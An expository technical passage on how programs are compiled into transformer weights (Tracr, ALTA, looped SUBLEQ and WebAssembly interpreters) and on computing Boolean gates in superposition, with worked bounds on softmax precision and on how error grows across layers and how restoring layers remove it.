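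Tracr does not accept every RASP program. A RASP program can combine two selections with AND or OR. If the network adds their scores, a position gets 2 when both selections mark it, 1 when only one does, and 0 otherwise. This works for AND, because after multiplication by 100 almost all the attention goes to the positions that score 2. For OR, positions that score 1 should get just as much attention, but they get almost none. Lindner and colleagues proved that, outside very restricted cases, no other scoring matrix solves the problem when the two selections use variables stored in separate directions. A programmer can avoid the problem by creating a new variable for each pair of values, but this takes many more dimensions. Two variables with ten values each need 20 dimensions separately and 100 as a pair.

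### How closely softmax picks out a position

Compiled programs rely on attention to read from exactly the right positions, but softmax gives every position some weight. The weight is proportional to e^(βs), where s is the position's score and β is the scaling factor, which is 100 in Tracr. Suppose a head should read one of n positions, and every wrong position scores at least g less than the right one. Each wrong position then gets at most e^(−βg) times the right one's weight, and so

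total weight on wrong positions ≤ (n − 1) e^(−βg)

With a gap of 1, keeping this limit at 0.01 requires:

| Positions | β |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 |

The required β grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. It is inversely proportional to the gap, so halving the gap doubles the required β. If all the values are 0 or 1 and the wrong positions receive a total attention weight of 0.01, the head reads a 1 as at least 0.99.

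Tracr multiplies its attention scores by 100, which is more than enough to separate the right positions from the wrong ones. Before scaling, the smallest gap in the scores is 1/2, between the extra token and the others. Even with that gap, the wrong positions in a sequence of 1,000 together get less than 10⁻¹⁸ of the attention, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

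When a head should average several positions, a large β magnifies small differences between scores that ought to be equal. In the "x" program, suppose the fourth position reads from all four positions and an error raises the first position's score by 0.01. Multiplied by 100, the difference becomes 1, so the first position gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of each of the others, and the computed fraction is 0.65 instead of 0.5. Tracr accepts only one-hot variables as keys and queries, which prevents this as long as their entries are exactly 0 and 1.

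When a program has several layers, each head also receives errors from the layers below. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) proves that a large enough β still keeps the final error small. If the number of layers, the score gap and the size of the values are fixed, β again needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. In practice, though, gaps cannot be arbitrarily small. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (2024) uses exact selection in its proofs and softmax in its experiments. It reports that keys separated by the smallest angle a computer can represent are unusable, because rounding errors in later operations obscure the difference.

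### Loops and rules in ALTA

Tracr does not support loops that run until a condition is met. The MLPs it produces can also become very large, because a categorical lookup table with several inputs needs a neuron for every combination of their values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with a new language and compiler.

ALTA compiles a program into a single layer, made up of attention and an MLP, and the transformer applies this layer again and again. The program can name a variable that signals when a position has finished. One of Shaw and colleagues' examples computes parity, the XOR of all the input bits. Every position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first position starts as done. In each pass, two attention heads fetch the parity and the "done" flag of the position to the left. If the left neighbour is done and the position itself is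 not, the MLP replaces the position's parity with the XOR of the two parities and marks it as done. On the input 1, 0, 1 the parities change as follows:

| Pass | Parities | Positions done |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | First |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | First two |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | All |

The last position now holds 0, the parity of the whole input. An input of length N takes N − 1 passes.

ALTA writes the MLP as a list of rules. One rule in the parity program sets a position's parity to 1 if the position is not done, its parity is 0, its left neighbour is done and the neighbour's parity is 1. The compiler gives each rule one neuron. Since all variables here are one-hot, the neuron for this rule is a four-input ReLU AND gate, with a weight of 1 on the dimension for each condition and a bias of −3. Its output changes the stored parity by subtracting 1 from the dimension for "parity = 0" and adding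 1 to the dimension for "parity = 1".

The program needs seven rules. Two update the parity and one sets the "done" flag. The other four erase what the attention heads fetched, so the next pass does not add new values to the old ones.

ALTA's neurons use a clipped ReLU, which also caps the output at 1, as the extra neuron does in the two-neuron AND gate. If all four conditions hold, the clipping removes any error that raises the pre-activation but not one that lowers it. If only three hold, an error that raises the pre-activation reaches the output.

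Rules save a lot of space when only a few combinations matter. To check whether a five-letter string is one of 10,000 words, a full lookup table needs 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, neurons. ALTA needs one rule per word. Shaw and colleagues also compiled a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which commands such as "jump twice" must be translated into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons. The program runs in many small steps, so the longest examples take up to 512 layers.

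The compiled SCAN network was correct on the entire dataset. Another program adds two N-digit numbers in N + 2 layers, and its compiled network made no errors on sampled pairs of up to 50 digits. Both results come from tests, which don't prove that the networks are correct on every possible input.

More passes can also remove the need for high numerical precision. Shaw and colleagues point out that Chiang and Cholak's earlier construction for parity handles any length but needs more precise numbers as the maximum length grows. A version of the ALTA program in which each position finds its neighbour by relative position uses the same finite set of weights for every length but needs more layers of computation. Shaw and colleagues also studied whether training would find any of these programs.

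### A fixed transformer that runs any program

Tracr and ALTA produce new weights for every program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) instead uses one fixed set of weights that works as a processor, and puts the program in the input. The input is a table with one column per position. Separate columns hold the instructions, the memory, and a scratchpad for the current calculation. On each pass through a loop, the transformer updates the whole table, which becomes the next input.

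The processor has a single instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"). SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues to the next instruction. For example, if a holds 3 and b holds 5, running the instruction once leaves 2 at b, and the program continues. Running it again leaves −1, and the program jumps to c. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to write any computer program.

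The transformer begins each cycle by fetching an instruction. Every column has an address written in binary, with 1 and −1 as the digits. The scratchpad holds a program counter, the address of the current instruction. An attention head multiplies the program counter by each column's address, digit by digit, and adds up the products. With eight columns, the addresses have three digits, so a matching address scores 3 and any other scores at most 1.

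The scratchpad column also matches, because its key is the program counter. The head therefore attends equally to both columns and returns the average of the scratchpad's old contents and the instruction. The MLP doubles this average and subtracts the old contents, which leaves the instruction but also doubles any error in the average. A large constant switches this update off in all other columns, much like the constant M in the formula for multiplying a number by a bit.

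Softmax makes each of these reads slightly inexact. Giannou and colleagues guarantee an error of at most ε across the attention weights if β is at least ln(n³/ε). For 1,000 columns and an error of 0.01, this minimum is about 25, roughly twice the bound for a single read and far below Tracr's 100.

The fetched instruction contains the addresses a, b and c. Two heads use a and b to read the two numbers in the same way. The MLPs then subtract by the usual binary method of flipping the bits of the first number, adding 1, and adding the result to the second number. Writing the answer back to address b uses the same kind of head as reading, but the MLP updates the memory column instead of the scratchpad.

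The cycle then has to choose the next instruction. If m is a whole number, one simple test for whether to jump is

f = 1 − ReLU(m) + ReLU(m − 1)

which is 1 when m is zero or negative and 0 when it is positive. Let p be the address of the following instruction and q the jump address. The new program counter is, digit by digit,

2 ReLU(p − f) + 2 ReLU(q − (1 − f)) − 1

When f is 1, the first term is always 0, because no digit exceeds 1. The second term is 2 where q has a 1 and 0 where it has a −1, so subtracting 1 gives the digits of q. When f is 0, the formula gives p in the same way. A final layer returns every entry of the table to exactly −1, 0 or 1 if the errors are below 0.5.

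The complete cycle takes nine layers with two heads each, however long the program is. The width grows only with the number of digits in the addresses and stored numbers. A program stops when it reaches an instruction that subtracts 0 from −1 and jumps back to itself, after which the memory no longer changes.

Writing useful programs with subtraction alone is slow, so Giannou and colleagues also designed a version whose instructions can call ready-made functions such as matrix multiplication. This version has nine more layers than its deepest function. They describe 13-layer networks that approximately invert a matrix or train a smaller neural network held in the input.

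Later work built similar processors in other ways. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped 23-layer MLP can act as one without attention. *Loom* (2026) adds a compiler for a subset of the programming language C. Only about 8,000 of its transformer's weights, roughly 0.1%, are nonzero. Its attention reads only the highest-scoring position, so there is no softmax error. On every program tested, the transformer gave the same results as a conventional interpreter for its instructions. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists other recent projects, which compile processors into pretrained language models.

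### Percepta's interpreter

Tzamos and colleagues at the company Percepta presented another transformer computer in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (11 March 2026). Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that ordinary compilers can produce from C programs. Giannou and colleagues' transformer rewrites its whole memory in every cycle, whereas Percepta's runs a program by adding one token at a time, as a language model does when it writes text. To use a stored value, Percepta's transformer has to find the earlier token that holds it.

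Finding one token among millions requires keys that stand out clearly. One way is to give position j the key (2j, −j²) and to use the query (i, 1) when looking for position i. The score is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. For i = 5, the scores near the right position are:

| j | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |

The two neighbours score 1 less than the right position, the next two 4 less, and the next two 9 less. The general bound assumes that every wrong position scores only 1 less, so it greatly overstates the error here. With these keys, the total wrong weight is at most about 2e^(−β), so a β of 5.3 keeps it below 0.01 for a sequence of any length.

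These keys become unreliable at large positions because the scores grow with the square of the position, while the gap between the best score and the second best stays at 1. The common 32-bit number format stores every whole number only up to 2²⁴, which is 4,096², so beyond about position 4,096 the two scores can round to the same number. In the 64-bit format, this problem begins near position 95 million.

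Keys with only two dimensions also make the search faster. Normally, attention computes a score for every earlier token, so each step takes longer as the run continues. Two-dimensional keys are points in a plane, and the highest-scoring one is always a corner of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The corners have a natural order around the shape, so a program can find the best one by repeatedly halving the search range. For a million keys, this takes about 20 halvings. The search returns only the best key, so attention uses that key's value instead of softmax's weighted average.

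The performance claims come from the company itself. Tzamos states that the model can run C code reliably for millions of steps in seconds. *The Internalization of Computation*, a commentary on the demonstration, repeats figures of 33,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and less than three minutes to solve "the world's hardest Sudoku". At that speed, a million tokens take 30 seconds, so "millions of steps" would take a minute or more if each step produces at least one token.

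At least one outsider, the blogger @austegard.com, has tried to validate Percepta's claims. The resulting post, *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, accepts the basic claim, as its title indicates. That verdict supports the idea of running programs inside a transformer, but it does not confirm the reported speeds.

### How compiled transformers differ from ordinary ones

Tracr, ALTA and the transformer layers that Giannou and colleagues define all leave out layer normalisation, a standard part of language models. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the vector at each position so that its entries have a fixed mean and spread. This would interfere with numerical variables, because a value of 1/2 in the `frac_prevs` dimension would become a different number depending on the values in the other dimensions. One-hot variables cause less trouble. If every variable were one-hot and always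 had a value, all the vectors at a given layer would have the same mean and spread before normalisation, so fixed weights could undo it.

ALTA also uses the clipped ReLU in place of a standard nonlinearity, and its MLPs have four layers instead of two when a program includes numerical variables. Its standard version lets every position read from later positions, which a language model's attention does not allow. Giannou and colleagues feed in vectors instead of tokens and keep the addresses in separate rows, whereas many transformers add position information to the token's vector. RASP and ALTA programs produce definite answers, so they cannot express a language model's probabilities over possible next tokens. Because of such differences, Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled transformers as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

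Compiled transformers also use far more dimensions than they need, since each variable keeps its own directions even in layers that do not use it. To test how much of this space they could save, Lindner and colleagues kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions and expands it again whenever a layer reads from it. For the "x" program, 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14. The trained matrix dropped the dimensions for irrelevant letters and mostly kept separate ones for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The dimensions that encode positions overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is 1 at a time.

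The compressed network for the sorting program was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layers produced different outputs from the original ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compiled program stores each number's target position as a one-hot variable, whereas the compressed network appeared to store it as a single number.

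## Computing more gates than there are neurons

A network built gate by gate needs roughly one neuron for every gate. If only a few features are 1 at any one time, the gates can share neurons, and the network can compute many more gates than it has neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied this with a task called the universal AND. The input is m Boolean features, at most s of which are active (equal to 1) at once, and the network has one layer of ReLU neurons. Each pair of features must have a read-off, a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant, that equals the pair's AND to within a tolerance ε. The direct solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

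Combined with the inputs, the ANDs also give the OR and XOR of every pair, as in the earlier ReLU formulas.

The task is trivial if ε can be 1/4 or more, because the sum x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 needs no neurons and is off by exactly 1/4 on all four inputs. No other weighted sum of the inputs does better. For any such sum, the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the correct totals are 1 and 0. The four errors must make up this difference of 1, so at least one is 1/4 or larger.

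### Sharing neurons between pairs

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with weight 1 on each and a bias of −1. If t of its features are active, it outputs t − 1, or 0 if t is 0. The read-off for a pair of features is the average output of the neurons that read both.

A small example uses chosen subsets instead of random ones. Eight features, A to H, have 28 pairs. Fourteen neurons read four features each:

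ABCD, EFGH, ABEF, CDGH, ABGH, CDEF, ACEG, BDFH, ACFH, BDEG, ADEH, BCFG, ADFG, BCEH

Every pair appears in three of these sets, and every group of three features appears in exactly one. The read-off for A AND B is therefore the average of three neurons:

| Active features | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Average | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
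| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C, E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A, C, E, G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If at most two features are active, the average is 1 when the AND is 1 and at most 1/3 when it is 0. Subtracting 1/6 from every read-off reduces the largest error to 1/6, whereas the best possible without any neurons is 1/4. So 14 neurons compute 28 ANDs. The method fails with four active features, because A, C, E and G together produce the same average as A and B.

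### How much the pairs interfere

With random subsets, let d be the number of neurons and p the probability that a neuron reads a given feature. About p²d neurons read both features of a pair. Their average is never too low, because each of them outputs at least 1 when both features are active. It can be too high if they also read other active features. Any one of those features is read by a share p of the pair's neurons, so the expected errors are:

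| Active features in the pair | Output of a neuron that reads both | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | One less than the number of other active features it reads, or 0 | At most s²p²/2 |
| One | The number of other active features it reads | At most (s − 1)p |
| Both | 1 plus the number of other active features it reads | At most (s − 2)p |

When neither feature in a pair is active, a neuron outputs something only if it reads two other active features, so the error depends on p². The largest error comes from pairs with one active feature and is about sp.

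A smaller p means less interference, but each pair still needs enough neurons for its average to be reliable. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. The error is then about s log²m/√d, so a width of about s² log⁴m/ε² is enough. They use a looser bound on the error and state a width proportional to log⁸m/ε² for fixed s. Either way, the width grows only with a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows with m².

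The construction extends to ANDs of n features if the bias is −(n − 1). Sums of such ANDs can express any Boolean function. For example, the majority of x, y and w is xy + yw + xw − 2xyw, where each product is an AND. For larger n, each neuron has to read more features, which increases the interference, because otherwise too few neurons would read all n features of any particular AND. The errors of the separate ANDs also add up when the ANDs are summed.

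### Inputs that are already in superposition

In a deep network, the inputs to a layer may already be in superposition. Each feature is then a direction in a d-dimensional space, and the layer receives the sum of the active features' directions. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so the dot product of the input with a feature's direction recovers that feature, plus an error of about 1/√d from every other active feature.

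Hänni and colleagues build these dot products into the neurons' weights. A neuron that should read a set of features gets the sum of their directions as its weights. Each of the roughly pm features in the set, even an inactive one, adds an error. These errors have random signs, so one active feature causes a total error of about √(pm/d). Since p is about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, this comes to √m/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3).

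The paper's abstract gives this width as m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Its theorem for inputs in superposition states a smaller width, √m/ε², but the proof sketch omits the error calculation that supports it. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, ignoring the logarithmic factors and ε. Either would be far below the million dimensions needed to give each feature its own.

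### Random weights compute ANDs too

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the first-layer weights can be random. If they are drawn from a normal distribution and the biases are 0, every pairwise AND can still be read from the neurons' outputs, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Only the read-off has to be chosen, and for each pair of features it adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others.

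An example with four neurons and weights of 1 and −1 shows why this works. The read-off here is half the sum of the first two outputs minus half the sum of the last two.

| Active | Weights 1, 1 | Weights −1, −1 | Weights 1, −1 | Weights −1, 1 | Read-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

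When only one feature is active, it has the same effect on the neurons with equal signs as on those with opposite signs, so the subtraction cancels it. When both are active, their weights reinforce each other in the neurons with equal signs and cancel in the others. Without the ReLU, the −2 from the second neuron would cancel the 2 from the first, and the read-off would always be 0.

Other active features add z to each pre-activation. If z is 2 or more in all four neurons, no pre-activation falls below 0, and the read-off is 0 even when both features are active. Only neurons where z is small contribute to the signal, and there are fewer of them when more features are active. The read-off therefore has to be scaled to the number of active features. When that number varies, Hänni and colleagues add two layers in front to give all inputs roughly the same length.

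Random weights also avoid the problem with inputs in superposition. A random matrix turns each feature's direction into a fresh set of random weights, so neurons don't need to recover individual features first. The error stays roughly 1/√d for any number of features up to a fixed power of d, so by this measure random weights do better than the designed ones.

This result matters for interpretability researchers, who often test whether a network represents a property by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations. Hänni and colleagues point out that a probe for the AND of two features can succeed even if nothing in the network uses that AND. They suggest the same effect could explain why Marks, in 2024, could read the XOR of arbitrary concepts from language models.

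### Readable features and merely separable ones

Researchers often call a feature linearly represented if it is linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations is always higher when the feature is 1 than when it is 0. Hänni and colleagues use a stricter condition, calling a feature readable within ε if some weighted sum is always less than ε away from the feature's value. The sums for 1 are then at least 1 − 2ε higher than the sums for 0, a gap that can be arbitrarily small under linear separability alone.

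The gap matters when another gate uses the feature. Hänni and colleagues take inputs (x, y) from a square around the origin. One feature is 1 when x is positive, and the other is 1 when y is positive. Both are separable, but the usual AND gate, which adds its inputs, can't correctly compute their AND from x and y. The point (1, −0.5) has a higher sum than (0.1, 0.1), although only the second point has both features.

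They claim that no MLP layer can make the AND of these two features separable. In fact, three ReLU neurons can, because

min(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y)

is positive exactly when x and y both are. (The claim becomes true if the second feature is also 1 when y is exactly 0.) But the minimum is 0.001 at (0.001, 1) and −0.001 at (−0.001, 1), so the gap is still tiny. Stretching it to almost 1 would take a slope of about 500, and points even closer to the boundary would need a steeper one. A layer with fixed weights has a limited slope, so it cannot make this AND readable within any ε below 1/2.

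Features that can be read to within a small error ε don't have this problem. A threshold gate computes their AND exactly if ε is below 1/4. A ReLU gate can double the error, so in a deep network the error would keep growing unless later layers removed it.

### How many neurons are necessary

Adler and Shavit (2024) studied the limits of this sharing in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their task is to set the weights of a fixed architecture so that it computes the ANDs of m′ chosen pairs of features and outputs them in a chosen order.

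Their lower bound comes from counting. The same m′ pairs can be put in m′! different orders. Each order is a different function and requires different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits. A network of two n × n weight matrices with 8 bits per weight can store 16n² bits, so it needs at least 1,075 neurons per layer. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, n must grow at least in proportion to √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

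The argument holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections between neurons. It also applies to a network that performs no logic and only rearranges its m input features into a chosen order. Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. If only a few of m′ features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to log m′ is enough to represent which ones.

Allowing errors does not remove the bound. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which makes a different one of the ANDs equal to 1. They select a large set of orderings, any two of which differ on more than a fraction 2δ of these inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction δ of the inputs is still closer to the function it is meant to compute than to any other in the set, so its weights must identify that function. The choice of inputs matters because a network that always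 outputs 0 could be right almost every time on randomly chosen pairs of active features.

Much of the bound comes from the order of the outputs. Choosing which million ANDs to compute from the 1,999,000 pairs of 2,000 features takes about 2 million bits, and specifying their order takes another 18.5 million.

### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes any such list of ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. This exceeds their lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′). For a million ANDs, with base-2 logarithms and all constants set to 1, the formula for the construction gives about 19,900 neurons and the formula for the lower bound gives about 4,500.

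The network stores each input feature as a code, a random set of neurons whose size is proportional to log m. Averaging over a feature's code gives 1 if the feature is active and a value close to 0 otherwise. Each AND gate has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The weights send both of the gate's inputs to every neuron in the channel, and a bias of −1 makes each neuron output 1 only if both inputs are active. The next matrix averages over each channel and writes the result into a new code for the following layer.

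Conceptually, this expands the n stored values into m separate features and then compresses them again. Both steps are linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices for the two steps together beforehand, and the finished network contains only n × n matrices.

Output channels work as long as no input belongs to too many ANDs. An input used in t ANDs is connected to about t log m′ neurons. Outside any common channel, two such inputs share about t² log m′/√m′ neurons by chance. When t reaches the fourth root of m′, this accidental overlap contains as many neurons as a channel.

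For inputs used more often than this (more than about 32 times if there are a million ANDs), Adler and Shavit give each input one random set of neurons, as Hänni and colleagues do. These inputs are few enough that their interference stays small. ANDs that combine a frequent input with a rare one need a third method, which uses an extra gate to detect when two frequent inputs are active.

The random choices fail with a small probability. To rule this out, the builder tests every pair of active inputs and starts again if any output is wrong. The finished network makes no errors on permitted inputs, so any number of such networks can be chained together.

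### Why the two results are compatible

For a large enough number of features, Hänni and colleagues' width for separate inputs is smaller than the lower bound seems to allow. The width grows only with a power of log m, whereas the bound for all m(m − 1)/2 pairs grows slightly faster than m. The two papers make different assumptions:

| | Hänni and colleagues | Adler and Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Every pair of features | Any list of m′ pairs, in a chosen order |
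| Inputs | Separate or in superposition | In superposition |
| Outputs | Each has its own read-off | Stored in n neurons for the next layer |
| Active features | Any fixed number | Two, or more at a high cost |
| Error | Below ε | None |

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between the bounds to the task. The universal AND is always the same function, so its weights need not contain any information about which ANDs to compute or in what order. The difference in error does not explain the gap because, as they point out, thresholding removes any error below 1/2.

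A later layer still needs that information to use particular ANDs. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, it would be in the read-offs, each of which can have a weight for every neuron. Their neuron count excludes these weights.

### What the formulas give at realistic sizes

Both papers' upper bounds are asymptotic: they describe how the width grows with the number of features but don't give the constant factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features and call for an explicit analysis at finite widths. With an ε of 0.1 and a constant of 1, Hänni and colleagues' formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as the direct solution, so the theorem does not establish a saving even at a million features.

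For separate inputs, a more careful calculation gives a far better result. When at most two features are active, the read-off is exactly 1 if the AND is 1, and otherwise at most the share of the pair's neurons that also read some third feature. If this share never exceeds 0.2, subtracting 0.1 from every read-off keeps all errors within 0.1.

If each neuron reads each feature with probability 0.0875, then a given pair and third feature exceed 0.2 with probability at most e^(−0.000446d), where d is the number of neurons. This follows from a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a random count is likely to stray from its average. A thousand features have about 500 million such combinations. With 46,500 neurons, the probability that any of them exceeds 0.2 is below 1/2, so suitable subsets exist.

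With five active features, each third feature's share must stay below 0.05, and the best probability falls to about 0.021. The same method then gives:

| Features | Most active at once | One neuron per pair | Shared neurons sufficient for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 499,500 | 46,500 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 499,500 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 93,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 million |

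These widths are sufficient but may not be necessary. Sharing clearly helps for a million features, but for a thousand features it is only guaranteed to help if very few are active. The calculation doesn't cover inputs in superposition, which is the case that matters for stacking layers.

Adler and Shavit's construction is even more sensitive to the number of active features. Allowing v active features instead of two multiplies the width by a factor of order v2^v log m. For a million ANDs of a million features, if the constants are 1, the construction needs more than one neuron per AND once three features can be active.

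Some limit on how many inputs are active at once is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with the observation that a single layer that computed ANDs with far fewer neurons than ANDs, and without such a limit, would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which holds that finding two orthogonal vectors in a large collection takes nearly as long as checking every pair. Trained networks may not meet this sparsity condition. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and their theorems don't cover features with more than two values.

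## How error grows from layer to layer, and how restoring layers remove it

Gates that share neurons give slightly wrong outputs, and in a deep network those outputs are the inputs to the next layer. A construction that works for one layer may therefore fail after ten. Whether it does depends on how each layer changes the error in its inputs.

### How one layer passes on error

Let e be the largest error in any of a layer's inputs. The layer's sensitivity, K, is the largest factor by which it can magnify such an error. The layer may also add an error of its own, at most δ, for example from interference. Then

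new error ≤ K × e + δ

ReLU versions of two-input AND, OR and XOR all have a sensitivity of 2, because their outputs never change faster than x + y, and an error of e in each input can change that sum by 2e. NOT has a sensitivity of 1. A threshold gate has a sensitivity of 0 as long as the errors stay within its margin.

Applying the rule L times, with an initial error of e₀ and the same K and δ in every layer, gives:

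| K | Bound after L layers | With e₀ = δ = 0.001 and L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | e₀/2ᴸ + less than 2δ | 0.002 |
| 1 | e₀ + Lδ | 0.021 |
| 2 | 2ᴸe₀ + (2ᴸ − 1)δ | About 2,100 |

The bound for K = 2 is far above 1/2, where rounding fails, so it guarantees nothing after 20 layers.

### Doubling in a tree of XOR gates

A tree of XOR gates computes the parity of many bits. The lowest level combines the inputs in pairs, the next level combines those results in pairs, and so on. Suppose each gate computes ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), and every input should be 0 but arrives as 0.001. The correct output at every level is 0, but the tree gives:

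| Level | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.256 | 0.512 |

As long as the total is below 1, the tree adds up its inputs. With nine levels, it adds 512 inputs to get 0.512, which wrongly rounds to 1. If every gate also adds an error of 0.001, the tree can already fail at level eight, with an output of 0.511.

The XOR formula based on x − y gets this particular case right, but it too can double an error when the inputs differ.

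### Linear growth in an adder

Error grows more slowly in the ripple-carry adder, the chain of full adders described earlier. In each column, s is the sum of two number bits and the incoming carry, and the new carry is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2). If each number bit is off by at most 0.01, the error in s is at most the error in the incoming carry plus 0.02. The new carry changes no faster than s, so the bound on its error grows by 0.02 per column and reaches 0.64 after 32 columns.

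Some inputs reach this bound. Take the largest 32-bit number, which is all 1s, and add 0 to it, with every bit 0.01 too high. Every carry should be 0 and every sum bit should be 1:

| Column | Carry | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 26 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

From column 26 onwards, both the carry and the sum bit round to the wrong value.

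The error builds up only while the two number bits differ. If both are 0, s is at most 1.02 whatever the incoming carry is, so the new carry is at most 0.02. If both are 1, the new carry is at least 0.98. A wrong carry therefore requires at least 25 consecutive columns in which the bits differ, which happens in fewer than one in seven million random pairs of 32-bit numbers. An adder could pass every test on random pairs and still fail in the worst case.

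A full adder has three inputs, so its sensitivity is 3 if all three have the same error. With K = 3, the general rule gives an error bound above 0.5 at the fourth column. This bound is far too pessimistic, because only the carry's error comes from earlier columns.

### Restoring layers

A restoring layer moves every value that is close to 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one bit:

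R(z) = ReLU(2z − 1/2) − ReLU(2z − 3/2)

| z | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(z) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

A restoring layer turns values of 1/4 or less into 0 and values of 3/4 or more into 1. Within these safe bands the sensitivity is 0, so the layer removes all the error from earlier layers and adds only its own.

Suppose XOR layers and restoring layers alternate, and each layer adds an error of at most δ. The restored bits are then off by at most δ, and the next XOR layer raises this to at most 3δ. If 3δ is no more than 1/4, the next restoring layer removes this error. The network therefore tolerates an error of up to 1/12 in every layer, however many layers it has. Without restoring layers, errors of that size can grow to 7/12 after three XOR layers.

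Restoration takes two neurons per restored bit and one extra layer, plus copying neurons in a plain layered network. A builder doesn't have to restore everything at every step. In the XOR tree, the error after seven levels is 0.128 and only four values are left. Restoring them takes eight neurons and makes the last two levels exact. In the adder, restoring the carry after columns 12 and 24 takes four neurons in total and keeps every error at or below 0.24.

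The extra layer is also avoidable, because the gates can do the restoring themselves:

| Gate | Restoring formula | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| AND | R(x + y − 1) | 2 |
| OR | R(x + y) | 2 |
| XOR | R(x + y) − R(x + y − 1) | 4 |

Each gate's output is exact if both inputs are within 1/8 of the correct bits. An ordinary ReLU XOR followed by a restoring layer has the same tolerance and also uses four neurons, but it takes two layers.

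Restoration is particularly important in a network that runs in a loop, because the number of steps has no limit. For this reason, the looped transformer of Giannou and colleagues rounds its whole table at the end of every cycle.

### When an error leaves the safe band

Between 1/4 and 3/4, R doubles the distance from 1/2. Three restoring layers in a row take a bit that should be 0 but has risen to 0.4 down to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. If an XOR gate comes after the first restoring layer, two such bits, each now at 0.3, can combine to give 0.6. The next restoring layer moves this to 0.7, further from the correct answer of 0.

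Once an error exceeds 1/2, restoration makes it permanent. A restoring layer turns a 0 that has become 0.8 into an exact 1, which later layers cannot distinguish from a correct 1. A neuron that outputs the wrong bit at random causes the same problem, so protecting against such faults requires redundancy.

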